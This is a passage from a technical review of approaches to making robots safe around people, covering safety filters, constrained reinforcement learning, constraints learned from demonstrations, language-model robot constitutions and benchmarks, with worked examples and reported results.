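A single network can also fail to use information it already has. Wang, Wu and colleagues argue in *SALSA* that VLAs represent social features of a scene in their intermediate layers but don't act on them. They trained such a policy further on pairs of scenes, one containing a person and the other an object, and taught it to anticipate collisions. Its accuracy on a test of this kind rose from 53% to 93%, and near-collisions fell by 86.4%. This supports training safety into the policy, because no outside component had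 to supply the knowledge. It also shows that giving a network the whole image doesn't ensure that what it detects about people affects how the robot moves.

### Rude on one errand, helpful on another

Kabir and Mysorewala (2025), in *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots*, survey more than 100 studies of learned social navigation. The norms they discuss include keeping a suitable distance, being polite, not passing between people who are talking, and contextual appropriateness, meaning that the other norms depend on the situation. For example, a robot carrying laundry across the living room should go around two people in conversation, but if one of them has asked it for a glass of water, it has to approach them and perhaps interrupt.

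A designer can give a separate layer this information, just as Kim and colleagues let their guardrail use the fact that the pan is hot. The objection is that there are too many cases to write rules for. Fifty chores, twenty kinds of object and five kinds of bystander already make 5,000 combinations, and Wu and colleagues found it hard to select the right rules from a library of only 93. A policy that practises all its chores around people might learn what these cases have in common without anyone writing a rule for each one.

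Learning safety within each task would require practice in a great many situations, including dangerous ones that rarely occur. It would also require a training signal that changes with the task, which the best-known training methods mostly lack.

### Putting people into the reward

In reinforcement learning, a policy acts by trial and error and adjusts itself to collect more reward. For social navigation, the designer usually rewards reaching the goal and subtracts something for hitting people or coming too close to them. JESSI shows how this works. At each step of 0.25 seconds, its main reward is as follows, where d is the distance in metres from the robot's edge to the nearest person:

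| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The robot reaches its goal | +1 |
| It hits a person | −0.5 |
| It hits an obstacle | −0.05 |
| It is less than 0.2 metres from a person | −(0.2 − d) × 0.25 / 2 |
| None of these | 0 |

Two smaller terms reward progress towards the goal and discourage sharp turns.

The discomfort penalty is mild. A robot that spends a second 0.1 metres from somebody loses 0.05, a tenth of the penalty for a collision. But the policy learns from the total reward over the trip, so it can learn to move to the other side of the corridor early and avoid squeezing past someone. A filter that corrects one action at a time may intervene only once the robot has started to squeeze past.

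The reward also determines how much risk of hitting someone is worth taking to finish a trip on time. Suppose a robot can go through a gap now, with probability p of hitting someone, or wait, which harms nobody but makes it miss its deadline in 3% of trips. If a collision ends the trip, and the small terms are ignored, going through is worth (1 − p) − 0.5p, or 1 − 1.5p. Waiting is worth 0.97, so the reward favours going through whenever p is below 2%. Any reward of this form implies some such threshold, though nobody would write a 2% chance of hitting a pedestrian into a safety specification.

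Designers differ widely in how much more heavily they penalise hitting a person than hitting an object. Xia and colleagues give +20 for reaching the goal and −20 for a collision, whether the robot hits a person or a piece of furniture. Their discomfort penalty, which begins at 0.9 metres, also applies to both. JESSI's reward penalises hitting a person ten times as heavily as hitting an obstacle. Neither reward varies with the task, so both would penalise a robot for coming close enough to hand someone a pair of scissors.

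Van Der Meer and colleagues trained JESSI in three ways to find out whether perception should learn from the task. All three versions began with the same perception stage, which had been trained on labelled simulations to locate people. In joint training, the navigation reward could also change the perception stage. In modular training, perception kept learning, but only from the labels. In the third version, they froze perception and trained only the rest of the policy. The main test covered nine kinds of scenario, such as doorways and crossing traffic, with up to ten people. The last column shows the share of the route on which the robot was more than 0.5 metres from everyone.

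| Policy | Reached goal | Hit a person | Hit an obstacle | Ran out of time | Over 0.5 m from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JESSI, joint training | 94.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 4.0% | 90.1% |
| JESSI, modular training | 94.9% | 0.3% | 1.7% | 3.1% | 88.2% |
| JESSI, frozen perception | 95.1% | 0.1% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 87.9% |
| Plain end-to-end network | 86.3% | 0.2% | 12.6% | 0.9% | 87.6% |
| Risk-calculating planner | 79.6% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 18.5% | 93.5% |

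JESSI reached its goal more often than the other methods, which is good evidence that learning helps a robot get through a crowd without freezing in place. The comparison between its three versions gives much less support for learning everything together. Joint training kept the robot farther from people for about two percentage points more of the route, but the version with frozen perception reached its goal slightly more often. Differences this small might not reappear if the models were retrained. The frozen perception stage is also the closest of the three to a component that engineers could reuse, and using it barely reduced performance.

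The table gives little evidence about which method is best at not hitting people, because such collisions were very rare with all of them. JESSI's low rate of collisions with obstacles is also partly due to a fixed rule that shrinks its range of permitted movements when the laser detects something nearby. When the researchers added the same rule and a matching way of choosing actions to the plain end-to-end network, its obstacle collision rate fell from 12.6% to 1.5%.

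### Simulated crowds and real ones

Van Der Meer and colleagues trained JESSI among simulated people who could not see the robot, so that avoiding collisions would depend entirely on the policy. This cautious choice bears directly on the freezing robot problem, because nobody made room for JESSI during training and it had no chance to learn when people would. In the tests, the people could see the robot and avoid it, which partly explains the near-zero collision rates.

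Other simulators have similar limits. Xia and colleagues compare seven earlier platforms for testing social navigation. Five move people by hand-written rules, either the social force model, in which goals attract people and obstacles repel them, or ORCA, in which everyone shares responsibility for avoiding collisions. Another, SocNavBench, replays the recorded paths of real pedestrians. Those paths are realistic, but the pedestrians can't react to the robot because it wasn't there when they were recorded.

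NavIsaacLab generates simulated pedestrians' paths with a network trained on human movement and gives the pedestrians jointed bodies that can turn and lose their balance. They collided with one another or with other moving agents at a rate of 7.8%, compared with 17.2% when the social force model chose their paths. Real pedestrians still collide far less often, so a policy trained among the simulated ones may learn behaviour that is wrong around real people.

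Critics of learned navigation therefore doubt that it will work outside the simulator. In *Winding Through*, Mavrogiannis, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) argue that end-to-end policies need enormous amounts of experience, and that no simulator yet reproduces how crowds behave around a robot. Their planner instead makes the crude assumption that everyone will keep moving at their current velocity. It also rewards progress in passing people. As a robot and a pedestrian pass each other, the line between them rotates, and the planner favours paths that keep it rotating in the same direction. This makes the two less likely to keep stepping to the same side and blocking each other.

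In simulations with three people, the learned policy CADRL kept an average minimum distance of 0.68 metres from people when ORCA controlled them, and 0.97 metres when CADRL itself did. A robot's apparent safety can therefore depend heavily on which model controls the simulated people. The best versions of the new planner kept 0.83 and 1.17 metres in the same two settings. The team then ran a real robot among three of its own members, with 20 trials for each method. The new planner again kept farther away than CADRL and took a similar time, although CADRL had been faster in simulation.

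The result is limited evidence against learning. On the real robot, the planner used CADRL, a learned policy, to generate possible paths and a hand-written objective to choose between them. The people around the robot were also walking normally to fixed destinations and had been told to treat it as a pedestrian. Mavrogiannis and colleagues acknowledge that their planner would not respond properly to people who were distracted or in a rush. Learned policies have also improved since then. Van Der Meer and colleagues ran JESSI on two real robots after further training in simulation, but they give no success or collision rates for those trials. Kabir and Mysorewala still list the move from simulation to real robots and the lack of standard measures of social behaviour among the field's main unsolved problems.

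### Training a household robot under a cost limit

If a policy is trained on a single reward, it can make up for a collision by reaching more goals. Constrained reinforcement learning is meant to prevent this by measuring harm separately from reward and limiting it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, were among the first to apply it to a VLA. They took SPOC, a policy that had learned household tasks by imitation, and trained it further in simulated houses on three tasks: finding an object, picking one up, and doing both in sequence.

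Their original aim was that no run should ever incur any safety cost. Reinforcement learning can't solve that problem directly, so they replaced it with a limit on the average:

maximise J_r(θ) subject to J_c(θ) ≤ b

Here θ stands for the policy's weights, J_r is the expected task reward, J_c is the expected total safety cost of a run, and b is the limit.

To enforce the limit during training, the algorithm subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and keeps adjusting λ:

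λ_new = λ + α · (J_c − b)

α sets the size of the adjustment, and λ never falls below zero. While the policy causes more harm than the limit allows, λ rises and safety counts for more. Once harm drops below the limit, λ falls and training can give the task more weight. The designer chooses how much harm is acceptable, and the algorithm finds the penalty needed to meet that limit.

This worked better than a fixed penalty. In the object-finding task, a policy trained only for success found the object in 82.2% of runs, with an average cost of 12.36. Subtracting a fixed penalty of 1 per unit of cost reduced the cost to about 4.76, but success fell to 75.0%. SafeVLA cut the cost to 1.85 and found the object in 86.5% of runs. Across the three tasks, Zhang and colleagues report that SafeVLA had a safety cost 83.58% lower and a success rate 3.85% higher than the policy trained only for success, so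 improving safety didn't reduce success, at least in these houses.

Too strict a limit also lowered the success rate. The robot found the object in 86.8% of runs when the team set the limit at half the original policy's cost, and almost as often at a fifth, but the rate fell to 82.2% at a tenth.

None of this was safety around people, because the simulated houses had no people in them. Training penalised the policy for displacing objects unrelated to the task or driving into things that could damage the robot. The project page for *SafeVLA* describes a later version with five kinds of hazard: corners, blind spots, fragile collections, precariously placed objects and dangerous equipment. A policy that has learned not to knock over vases may well be gentler around a child, but a child, unlike a vase, can run towards the robot or reach for what it is holding.

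SafeVLA is also an awkward example for the view that safety depends on the task, because its safety costs are the same whatever the instruction. Zhang and colleagues count this as a limitation. *SafeDojo* (2026) tries to correct it by making safety costs depend on the instruction. A video-generation model predicts the results of the robot's actions, and the policy learns from the predicted costs.

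Zhang and colleagues present the separation of safety from success as an achievement, concluding that SafeVLA's safety is independent of whether it succeeds, but their figures don't quite support this. In the policy trained only for success, failed runs tended to be the harmful ones, with a correlation of −0.39 between cost and success. For SafeVLA the correlation was weaker, at −0.18, but some link probably remains. The p-value is 0.014, so their test doesn't reject independence at the 1% level but would at the more usual 5% level.

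Oh and colleagues' objection to limits on average cost is more serious. The limit for the object-finding task was about 2.5 per run. A policy would meet it if 99 runs had zero cost and the hundredth had a cost of 250. No SafeVLA run came close to that in the tests. Its worst run had a cost of 10, compared with 358 for the other policy's worst. But each task had at most 200 test runs, and 200 runs without a disaster are compatible with a true disaster rate as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, a robot that fetched twenty things a day would cause a disaster about twice a week.

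The policy may also exceed the safety limit when its surroundings change. When the researchers changed the colours, lighting and materials of the houses together, success in the object-finding task fell only from 86.5% to 81.7%, but the average safety cost rose from 1.85 to 3.21, above the limit the policy had met in training. This was still far below the cost for the policy trained only for success, so most of the careful behaviour carried over.

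Later work tries to make learned safety less dependent on averages. *ShieldVLA* (2026) trains a second network to estimate whether the robot can still avoid an unsafe state. The policy learns to do its task while the robot can comfortably avoid such a state, and to get back to safety when it is close to losing that ability. Compared with SafeVLA, this lowered the safety cost by 57% on average over five benchmarks and raised the success rate by 0.13. Safety cost can be misleading on its own, because a robot that gives up early has less time to break anything. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests policies on SafeVLA's benchmark, therefore reports safety cost together with task completion and run length.

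Better training doesn't resolve Kim and colleagues' concern that a policy may make mistakes with nothing outside it to stop them. *VLSA* (2025) makes the same objection to SafeVLA. Zhang and colleagues don't dispute it, and they write that real-world robots will also need external protection, such as physical barriers or filters.

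## The case for shared knowledge applied task by task

A separate safety layer needs a way to detect that the pan is hot, and a robot trained chore by chore may never have practised carrying a hot pan past a child. Some researchers therefore separate the harms to avoid from the behaviour that prevents them. They hold that the harms are mostly the same in every job, since no chore excuses burning, cutting or crushing a bystander, but that the behaviour depends on the task. The robot should stay a metre away with the pan, keep wiping with the cloth, and offer the father the handles of the scissors.

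In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), George Pappas, a roboticist at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the example of a robot that may pour hot water into a mug but not onto somebody's hand. The same prohibition on scalding people applies in both cases, and the robot has to judge which of the two it is about to do.

If this view is right, engineers could supply the prohibitions once and reuse them for jobs nobody had in mind. Researchers have mainly tried to get these prohibitions from recordings of tasks done safely and from large models pretrained on text and images.

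### Inferring a rule from what experts avoid

In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) infer unstated safety rules from demonstrations, a method called inverse constraint learning. These rules can apply to more than one task. For example, nobody tells a friend who is making toast not to break the plates, and the same rule applies when the friend is washing up. Writing down all such rules for a robot would take a long time, and its owner would forget some.

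For each task, the method needs the reward and demonstrations by an expert who does the task safely. It uses the reward to work out what the expert gave up. If someone carrying plates to the table walks around a play mat when crossing it would be quicker, she probably has a reason not to.

Training is a game with two alternating steps. In one step, a learner solves the same kind of problem as SafeVLA, looking for the policy π that earns the most reward under a cost limit:

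maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ J_c(E)

Here the cost comes from breaking c, the current guess at the constraint, and the limit is the cost that the expert, E, would incur. In the other step, the algorithm revises c so that it penalises what the learner does and the expert doesn't:

choose c to maximise J_c(π) − J_c(E)

The learner then has to earn its reward another way, and if the expert never behaves that way either, the next version of c will probably penalise that too. Kim, Swamy and colleagues prove that after enough rounds, at least one of the learned constraints produces a policy that earns as much reward as the expert and breaks the true constraint hardly any more often than the expert does.

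### Why one task gives too strict a rule

Experts leave many things undone for reasons unrelated to safety. Suppose a kitchen has three areas a robot could cross: the play mat where the child sits, the middle of the floor, and a strip by the window. The table shows where the learner and the expert spend their time in two jobs.

| Job | | Play mat | Middle | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying plates | Learner | 60% | 20% | 20% |
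| Carrying plates | Expert | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Watering plants | Learner | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Watering plants | Expert | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The algorithm scores a constraint by the learner's time in the forbidden areas minus the expert's. If it sees only the plate-carrying, forbidding the mat scores 60, but forbidding both the mat and the window scores 80. It picks the stricter rule, and the robot can never water the plants. In the watering job, forbidding the mat scores 50, while forbidding both areas scores only 90 − 80 = 10. Over the two jobs together, forbidding the mat alone wins by 110 to 90. (The version for several tasks is blunter, because it considers only constraints that the experts satisfy in every task, which rules out forbidding the window at once.)

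Two tasks are enough here because the kitchen has only three areas. To identify a constraint exactly, the algorithm may need as many different experts as there are combinations of state and action, which could mean 400 for a room with 100 positions and four possible moves. Kim, Swamy and colleagues therefore also prove a weaker result, that the learned constraint will work well on average in new tasks if the demonstrated tasks are a random sample of those the robot will face. Halving the permitted error takes about four times as many demonstrated tasks. Even if the constraint works well on average, the robot can still be dangerous in a particular task.

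Combining tasks can also make a rule too lax. Suppose one expert wipes the table 0.3 metres from the child and another keeps a hot pan a metre away from her. A constraint based only on distance has to allow 0.3 metres, because the first expert works that close, so the robot could bring the pan that close too. The constraint could cover both tasks if it also used the temperature of the held object, but someone has to realise that temperature matters. The method assumes that the safety constraint is the same for every task, and whether that is true depends on which facts the constraint can use.

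### Mazes, new bodies and curved boundaries

Kim, Swamy and colleagues tested their method on a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. With a single task, the algorithm recovered a speed limit and a boundary line, although the researchers had specified which quantity to use and that the rule was linear. They then gave it expert demonstrations of ten routes through a maze. The algorithm practised without the real walls and had to infer the walls' positions from the experts' detours.

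A constraint learned from one route through a maze included nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning a separate constraint from each task and then combining them, either by averaging or by taking the strictest, didn't work either. When the algorithm learned from all ten tasks together, it roughly recovered the maze's real walls, and its policies matched the experts' reward and safety.

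This is good evidence that using several tasks can correct a rule that is too strict. But it isn't evidence that the rules protecting people are the same in every task, because the researchers put the same walls in every task. They also tested the constraint on the tasks that had supplied the demonstrations, and walls don't move around as children do.

Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) did transfer a learned constraint in an earlier experiment, reported in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They taught it to the same kind of simulated robot, an Ant, then applied it to an Ant with two disabled legs and to a simpler robot with a different goal. Both did as well as an expert. Constraints from two rival methods also prevented violations, but they blocked so much else that the robots earned less reward than one trained with no constraint. The researchers could include the simpler robot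 only after relearning the constraint from the Ant's position alone, because the rest of the Ant's state described legs that the other robot didn't have.

Peng and Billard (2024) point out in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* that earlier methods for learning constraints from demonstrations had mostly recovered straight boundaries. Their method can learn curved ones, such as the space around and above some cups, and the robot still avoided that space when the researchers moved its start and goal. But the user has to choose how far a state must be from everything the expert did before the algorithm treats it as forbidden. If that distance is set to zero, almost everything the expert didn't do becomes forbidden. Peng and Billard consider some such choice unavoidable, since infinitely many constraints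 fit the same demonstrations. If the constraint were to keep away from a child, an engineer would still influence the safe distance, though less directly than by specifying it.

### Asking a language model what could go wrong

A large language model already contains a lot of information about hot pans and small children, so engineers can ask it for safety rules instead of collecting demonstrations. A lower layer then has to turn the answers into motion. Brunke and colleagues built an early example, a filter that kept a cup of water away from books.

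The system queries the language model about which places to avoid, whether the robot should take extra care near each object, and whether it may tilt what it is holding. Each answer changes a different part of the control barrier function's calculation. A forbidden place becomes a region where h is negative. A need for care lowers the permitted rate of approach, which fell to a quarter in one demonstration where the team set the level of care by hand. If the held object must stay upright, the filter penalises rotation.

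On a test set of just over 50 constraints, the language model found 99% of the correct ones when the researchers asked about them one at a time, but only 60% of the constraints it proposed were correct. At those rates, it would add about 33 unnecessary constraints to a scene with 50 real ones. Adding unnecessary constraints is safer than missing real ones, but too many could leave a robot with nowhere to put the pan. Performance on new scenes may be worse, because the team adjusted the wording of its prompts until the model did well on this set.

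The team also trained motion policies for five carrying tasks in a real kitchen and used the filter with them. The filter stopped the robot from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a pressurised can on a stove. The team did not have to retrain the language model for these tasks. But these constraints, too, were about objects and not people.

### Robot constitutions and the ASIMOV benchmark

A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that engineers put in a model's instructions. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, wanted rules for rare dangers that nobody would think to write down. They took photographs of homes and offices and used one model to generate a way to make each scene riskier, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and another to produce the altered picture. They then used the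 first model to generate good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules against the bad ones.

The same process supplied test questions for a benchmark called ASIMOV. In one scene, a child watches a robot sorting rubbish at a public bin, and the model has to decide whether an instruction to ignore the child and carry on crushing is undesirable. With the best-scoring generated constitution, the model agreed with people's judgements 84.3% of the time. Automatic amendments, which add nuance to overly crude rules, raised one constitution's score from 68.7% to 80.6% and tended to make the rules more general.

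The answers to some of the questions depend on the robot's job. Grasping a chainsaw to cut a leg off a table may be fine for a demolition robot but not for a butler robot clearing the dishes. Sermanet and colleagues use the same procedure everywhere to produce and amend rules, but they don't propose one constitution for every robot, because laws and customs differ.

The next version of the benchmark separates shared knowledge from its application more clearly. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models understand injuries that could happen around any machine, using scenarios based on hospital reports, and whether they can follow the limits of a particular robot, such as a maximum load of 10 kilograms per arm. The three best models at the time identified the likely injury from a written description in 92.3% of cases on average.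 When the danger appeared in a video, accuracy was 40 percentage points lower for GPT-5 and 27 points lower for Claude Opus 4.1, two of those three models. Models broke the robot-specific limits in 38.6% to 75% of tests.

So the models did well on knowledge of how people get hurt but much worse at applying a rule to a particular robot and scene. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of the last moment at which a robot could still prevent an injury were also off by about 0.75 seconds on average. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.2 metres in that time.

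Those models are now more than a year old. In July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a reasoning model that plans a robot's work and passes each step to a separate VLA. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that it can direct any lower-level VLA and beats its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. It stopped a humanoid when somebody came near and let it resume work only after the area was clear.

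The company released a benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, on the same day. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) explains that it tests whether the reasoning model can supervise the VLA. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the model has to refuse tasks that break the robot's limits, stop the robot when a person is dangerously close, keep the VLA away from jobs it probably can't do, and ask for help when an instruction is unclear. This tests the shared view better than multiple-choice questions do, because the model has to act on what it knows.

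Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that the feature that stops work when people enter is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Stopping can also be the wrong response, as with the hot pan. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) criticises guardrails that only block actions. Many household dangers arise while the robot is carrying out a harmless instruction, so it should remove the danger and finish the job. The paper instead proposes a memory of reusable safety skills that the robot adapts to the situation.

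### Consulting a model only when somebody is close

Large models are slow, so another approach is to use one only when needed. In *Think When It Matters*, Ahmadi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) built a navigation system called HUMA on top of Falcon, a policy already trained by reinforcement learning to move among people. Falcon steers most of the time. HUMA tracks the share of recent steps in which the robot was more than a metre from everyone, and switches control to a vision-language model when that share falls too low. The model uses a processed depth image to choose the next eight moves.

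The model did well as long as the simulator paused while it worked. The table covers one set of simulated indoor scenes, where NavThinker was the strongest earlier method.

| Method | Reached goal | Hit a person |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon alone | 56.3% | 41.2% |
| NavThinker | 59.5% | 39.1% |
| HUMA, simulator paused | 62.1% | 34.5% |
| HUMA, realistic timing | 56.9% | 40.2% |

With realistic timing, HUMA did worse than NavThinker and barely better than Falcon alone. Each call to the model took about 2.4 seconds, long enough for a person to walk almost 4 metres, and HUMA waits until the robot is already too close to somebody. The result suggests that good judgement about people is of little use if it arrives after they have moved. Ahmadi and colleagues describe another common failure, in which the model deals correctly with the person in front of the robot and then fills the rest of its plan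 with "forward". Faster hardware and shorter plans might fix much of this.

### What each system reuses

The systems share different things, and some of them share less than their descriptions suggest.

| System | Stays the same between jobs | Changes or needs training |
|---|---|---|
| Kim, Swamy and colleagues | The learned constraint | A policy for each task |
| Brunke and colleagues | The language model and the filter's method | The list of constraints for each scene and held object; a motion policy for each task |
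| Sermanet and colleagues | The constitution and the model that applies it | Rules for a different legal or cultural setting |
| Hansen and Xu | The reasoning model | The VLA or other controller beneath it |
| Ahmadi and colleagues | Falcon and over 99% of the vision-language model's weights | Under 1% of those weights, fine-tuned on examples of social navigation |

HUMA's entry describes how the team built it. HUMA only had to reach a point on the floor, so the experiments give no evidence on whether its social judgement would transfer to another kind of task.

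### Is the shared part really shared?

A critic could object that these systems only move the task-specific learning somewhere less visible. The rule "keep a safe distance for whatever you are holding" applies to every job, but it is useful only to a robot that has already learned the safe distance for a pan, a cloth and a pair of scissors. A constraint that takes the task as an input can store a separate rule for every task, in which case calling it a single constraint means very little.

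Some of the evidence supports the critic. In two cases, much of the difficulty lies in applying the rules or choosing among them. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that a very short constitution relies more on the judgement of the model applying it. Wu and colleagues' written rules were easy to share between tasks but hard to select from.

The best reply is that a rule can depend on facts about the situation without depending on which job the robot is doing. If the safe distance depends only on three levels of heat, whether the object is sharp, and five kinds of bystander, there are 30 cases to learn instead of 5,000 combinations of chore, object and bystander. A robot that has never ironed would still have a rule for keeping a hot iron away from a child. Engineers could test the objection by building the shared part without any examples of ironing and then checking whether it protects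 people while the robot irons. If it needs ironing examples first, the critic is right about that rule.

None of the experiments above held out a household job and then measured harm to bystanders during it. Brunke and colleagues' language model handled objects and scenes that the robot experiments hadn't included, which is encouraging. But heat and sharpness are the easy cases, because they are properties of the object. Who counts as a bystander depends on the instruction, as with the scissors, so at least that part of the shared knowledge has to take the task into account.

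### Where the three views disagree about facts

Much of the disagreement depends on questions that experiments can answer, such as how much enforcing safety from outside the policy interferes with the task. People who want a separate safety layer expect a good filter to interfere very little, while people who want safety inside the policy expect a filter to make robots hesitate and abandon jobs. On the shared-knowledge view, the amount of interference depends on what information the filter has. A filter that can't distinguish a cloth from a hot pan, for example, has to apply the pan's restrictions to both.

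They also disagree about whether a model of how people move will work with any planner. If engineers can move the model from one planner to another without making people less safe, knowledge about people can be a separate component. A model that works only with the planner it was trained alongside would make the case for learning everything together much stronger.

If people want robots to keep the same distance in every job and place, a separate layer could handle it. If the distance depends on a few facts, such as the robot's speed or what it is carrying, a shared rule could include them. But if it varies in ways that nobody can state in advance, the robot will have to learn it in each setting.

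Finally, a more skilful robot might harm people less even if nobody trains it to be careful. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites a benchmark in which tabletop policies with success rates above 90% were unsafe in 18–28% of episodes. But those policies might still have been safer than clumsier ones, and knocking over a pot is a different kind of failure from hitting a child. If skill makes robots safer around people, much of the work on filters and constitutions will become less urgent as robots improve. If it doesn't, better robots will do more jobs near people while remaining about as dangerous in each.

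## Does enforcing safety from outside cost the task anything?

Oh and colleagues proved in October 2025 that a safety filter doesn't have to make a robot worse at its task. Under certain conditions, a robot that learns its task with a filter in place can do it as well as the best robot that never enters a forbidden state. They call this a complete separation of safety and performance. The result is strong theoretical support for a separate safety layer, which many engineers expect to hurt performance because it overrides actions the policy selected to complete the task. But the conditions are strict, and a person walking near the robot makes them much harder to meet.

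### What a perfect filter does

In a simple example, a robot stands still on tile 1 in a row of six floor tiles. It has to reach a counter beside tile 5, while a child sits on tile 6. At each step, the robot can raise or lower its speed by 1 or keep it the same, up to a top speed of 2. It then moves forward a number of tiles equal to its new speed. The failure set contains every state in which the robot has reached tile 6.

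Five tiles and three speeds (0, 1 and 2) make 15 states outside the failure set, but the robot can't avoid failure from one of them. On tile 5 at speed 2, it hasn't touched the child yet, but braking only lowers its speed to 1, so it rolls onto tile 6. Oh and colleagues therefore build the filter around Ω*, the largest set of states from which the robot can always avoid failure. In this example, Ω* contains the other 14 states.

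An action is safe if it is certain to leave the robot in Ω*. A perfect filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged. Without the second requirement, a filter could stop the robot every time. On tile 3 at speed 1, for example, speeding up would take the robot to tile 5 at speed 2, so the filter must replace that action, perhaps with holding the speed at 1. If the policy brakes there, the filter must not interfere.

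The filtered environment is the ordinary environment with the filter built in. The policy proposes an action, the filter may change it, and the policy receives the resulting reward and new state. The policy doesn't need a description of the filter, just as it doesn't need equations for friction.

### The three parts of the theorem

The theorem assumes that every run starts in Ω*, the environment's rules don't change, rewards are bounded and a perfect filter exists. Its three parts cover safety during training, convergence and the quality of the final policy.

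The robot starts in Ω*, and every action that gets through the filter keeps it there, so it stays in Ω* throughout training, whatever the policy proposes. Even an untrained policy that chose its actions at random could not hit the child.

A learning algorithm that is proven to converge in ordinary environments of this kind also converges in the filtered one, because the filtered environment is itself an ordinary environment with fixed rules.

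Finally, the best policy in the filtered environment, run through the same filter, earns as much as the best safe policy. The proof compares two ways of choosing an action. Let V(s) be the most reward a robot can expect from state s onwards, r the immediate reward, γ the discount on later rewards, s′ the next state and φ the filter. Then

max over all a of [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · E V(s′)] = max over safe a of [r(s, a) + γ · E V(s′)]

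On the left side of the equation, the policy may propose any action, and the filter turns it into a safe one. On the right, the policy may choose only safe actions. The filter leaves safe actions unchanged, so both sides offer the same choices. The equation has only one solution for V, so the best achievable reward is also the same. If a policy's reward in the filtered environment is slightly below the best achievable there, it falls short of the best safe policy's reward by no more than that amount.

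The tiles show what the robot gains by learning with the filter in place. Without a filter, the robot can reach the counter in three steps by either of two routes.

| Step | Speeding up early | Speeding up late |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Tile 1, speed 0 | Tile 1, speed 0 |
| 1 | Tile 2, speed 1 | Tile 2, speed 1 |
| 2 | Tile 4, speed 2 | Tile 3, speed 1 |
| 3 | Tile 5, speed 1 | Tile 5, speed 2 |
| 4 | Tile 5, speed 0 | Hits the child |

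With the filter, the late route takes four steps to reach the counter, because the robot can't speed up on tile 3. A robot rewarded for arriving quickly would learn to speed up early, and the filter wouldn't slow it down. But the theorem gives no guarantee for a robot that trained without the filter and was rewarded only for reaching tile 5. That robot might have settled on the late route, and adding the filter afterwards would protect the child but make the trip one step longer.

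It also compares the filtered robot only with other robots that obey the rule. If the rule forbids the quickest way of doing a job, the filtered robot will be slower than one that ignores the rule, however good its filter is.

### A simulated car among pillars

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In one task, a small car drove to a goal among four pillars. In the other, it followed a circle as fast as it could inside a square wall. Hitting a pillar or crossing the wall was a violation.

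Exact methods for computing a perfect filter don't scale beyond about six dimensions, and the car's observations had at least 40, so the researchers trained networks to approximate one. They built two filters from these networks. The value-based filter used a network's estimate of whether an action was safe. The rollout filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of cautious driving, and allowed the action only if the car could come to rest safely.

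With the rollout filter, the car had no violations in five training runs of each task. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than either of the two unfiltered methods. Both filtered policies did the tasks at least as well as the unfiltered ones. In the circle task, the policy with the rollout filter learned faster and earned more reward, probably because it spent less of its training driving into the wall.

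This supports the theorem, but only the car moved in the simulation, so once it had stopped beside a pillar, it was safe for as long as it stayed there. A robot that has stopped beside a child is less certain to remain safe, because the child may move.

### When the obstacle can walk

Engineers can compute a filter once and use it for any number of tasks, as long as the failure set and the way the world behaves stay the same. In the kitchen, the failure set appears to change with the task, because the hot pan needs a metre of clearance and the cloth doesn't.

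An engineer could use one failure set for every job by adding the held object's temperature to the state. But somebody has to think of heat in advance, as with constraints learned from demonstrations. For the scissors, the state would also have to include who asked for them.

The theorem also requires certainty, so an action is unsafe if there is any chance that it takes the robot out of Ω*. If people could move at any speed, a moving robot would never be safe near them, so the engineer has to assume a maximum speed for them, such as the 1.6 metres per second in the factory separation formula. The engineer also has to exclude contact with a stationary robot from the failure set, since nobody can guarantee that a child won't walk into one. With both changes, Ω* consists roughly of the states in which the robot can stop before anybody reaches it, which is what the separation formula estimates.

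Even this version is difficult with the pan, which is still dangerous when the robot has stopped. The robot might have to keep retreating from a child who can easily outrun it. In a small kitchen, it may be unable to guarantee that the pan stays a metre away from her, whatever state it starts in. The only workable rule might be to put the pan down before she comes near.

It is also awkward to assume that behaviour follows fixed rules. Worst-case values can allow for changes in the robot's load, as in the factory, but people's habits change too. A child who has lived with a robot for a month may come closer to it than she did on the first day. A worst-case limit on walking speed works better here than a learned forecast would, because it doesn't depend on her habits.

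People also respond to what the robot does. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain that the original guarantee doesn't carry over directly to contests in which each player's safety depends on the other's strategy, and they prove a version for two-player games. If both players use perfect filters and play their best strategies, neither can gain by switching to another safe strategy. Each filter has to protect its player against anything the opponent might do, which is probably too cautious for a bystander, who isn't trying to defeat the robot. But the result about best strategies also assumes that both players stick to safe actions, and a child may not.

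Finally, a run may not start in Ω*. If a child bursts through a door just in front of a moving robot, every available action may lead to contact, leaving even a perfect filter with no safe action to choose. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) built a learned filter for such cases. If a safe action exists, the filter looks for the one closest to the policy's proposal. Otherwise, it moves towards the action with the lowest predicted peak harm.

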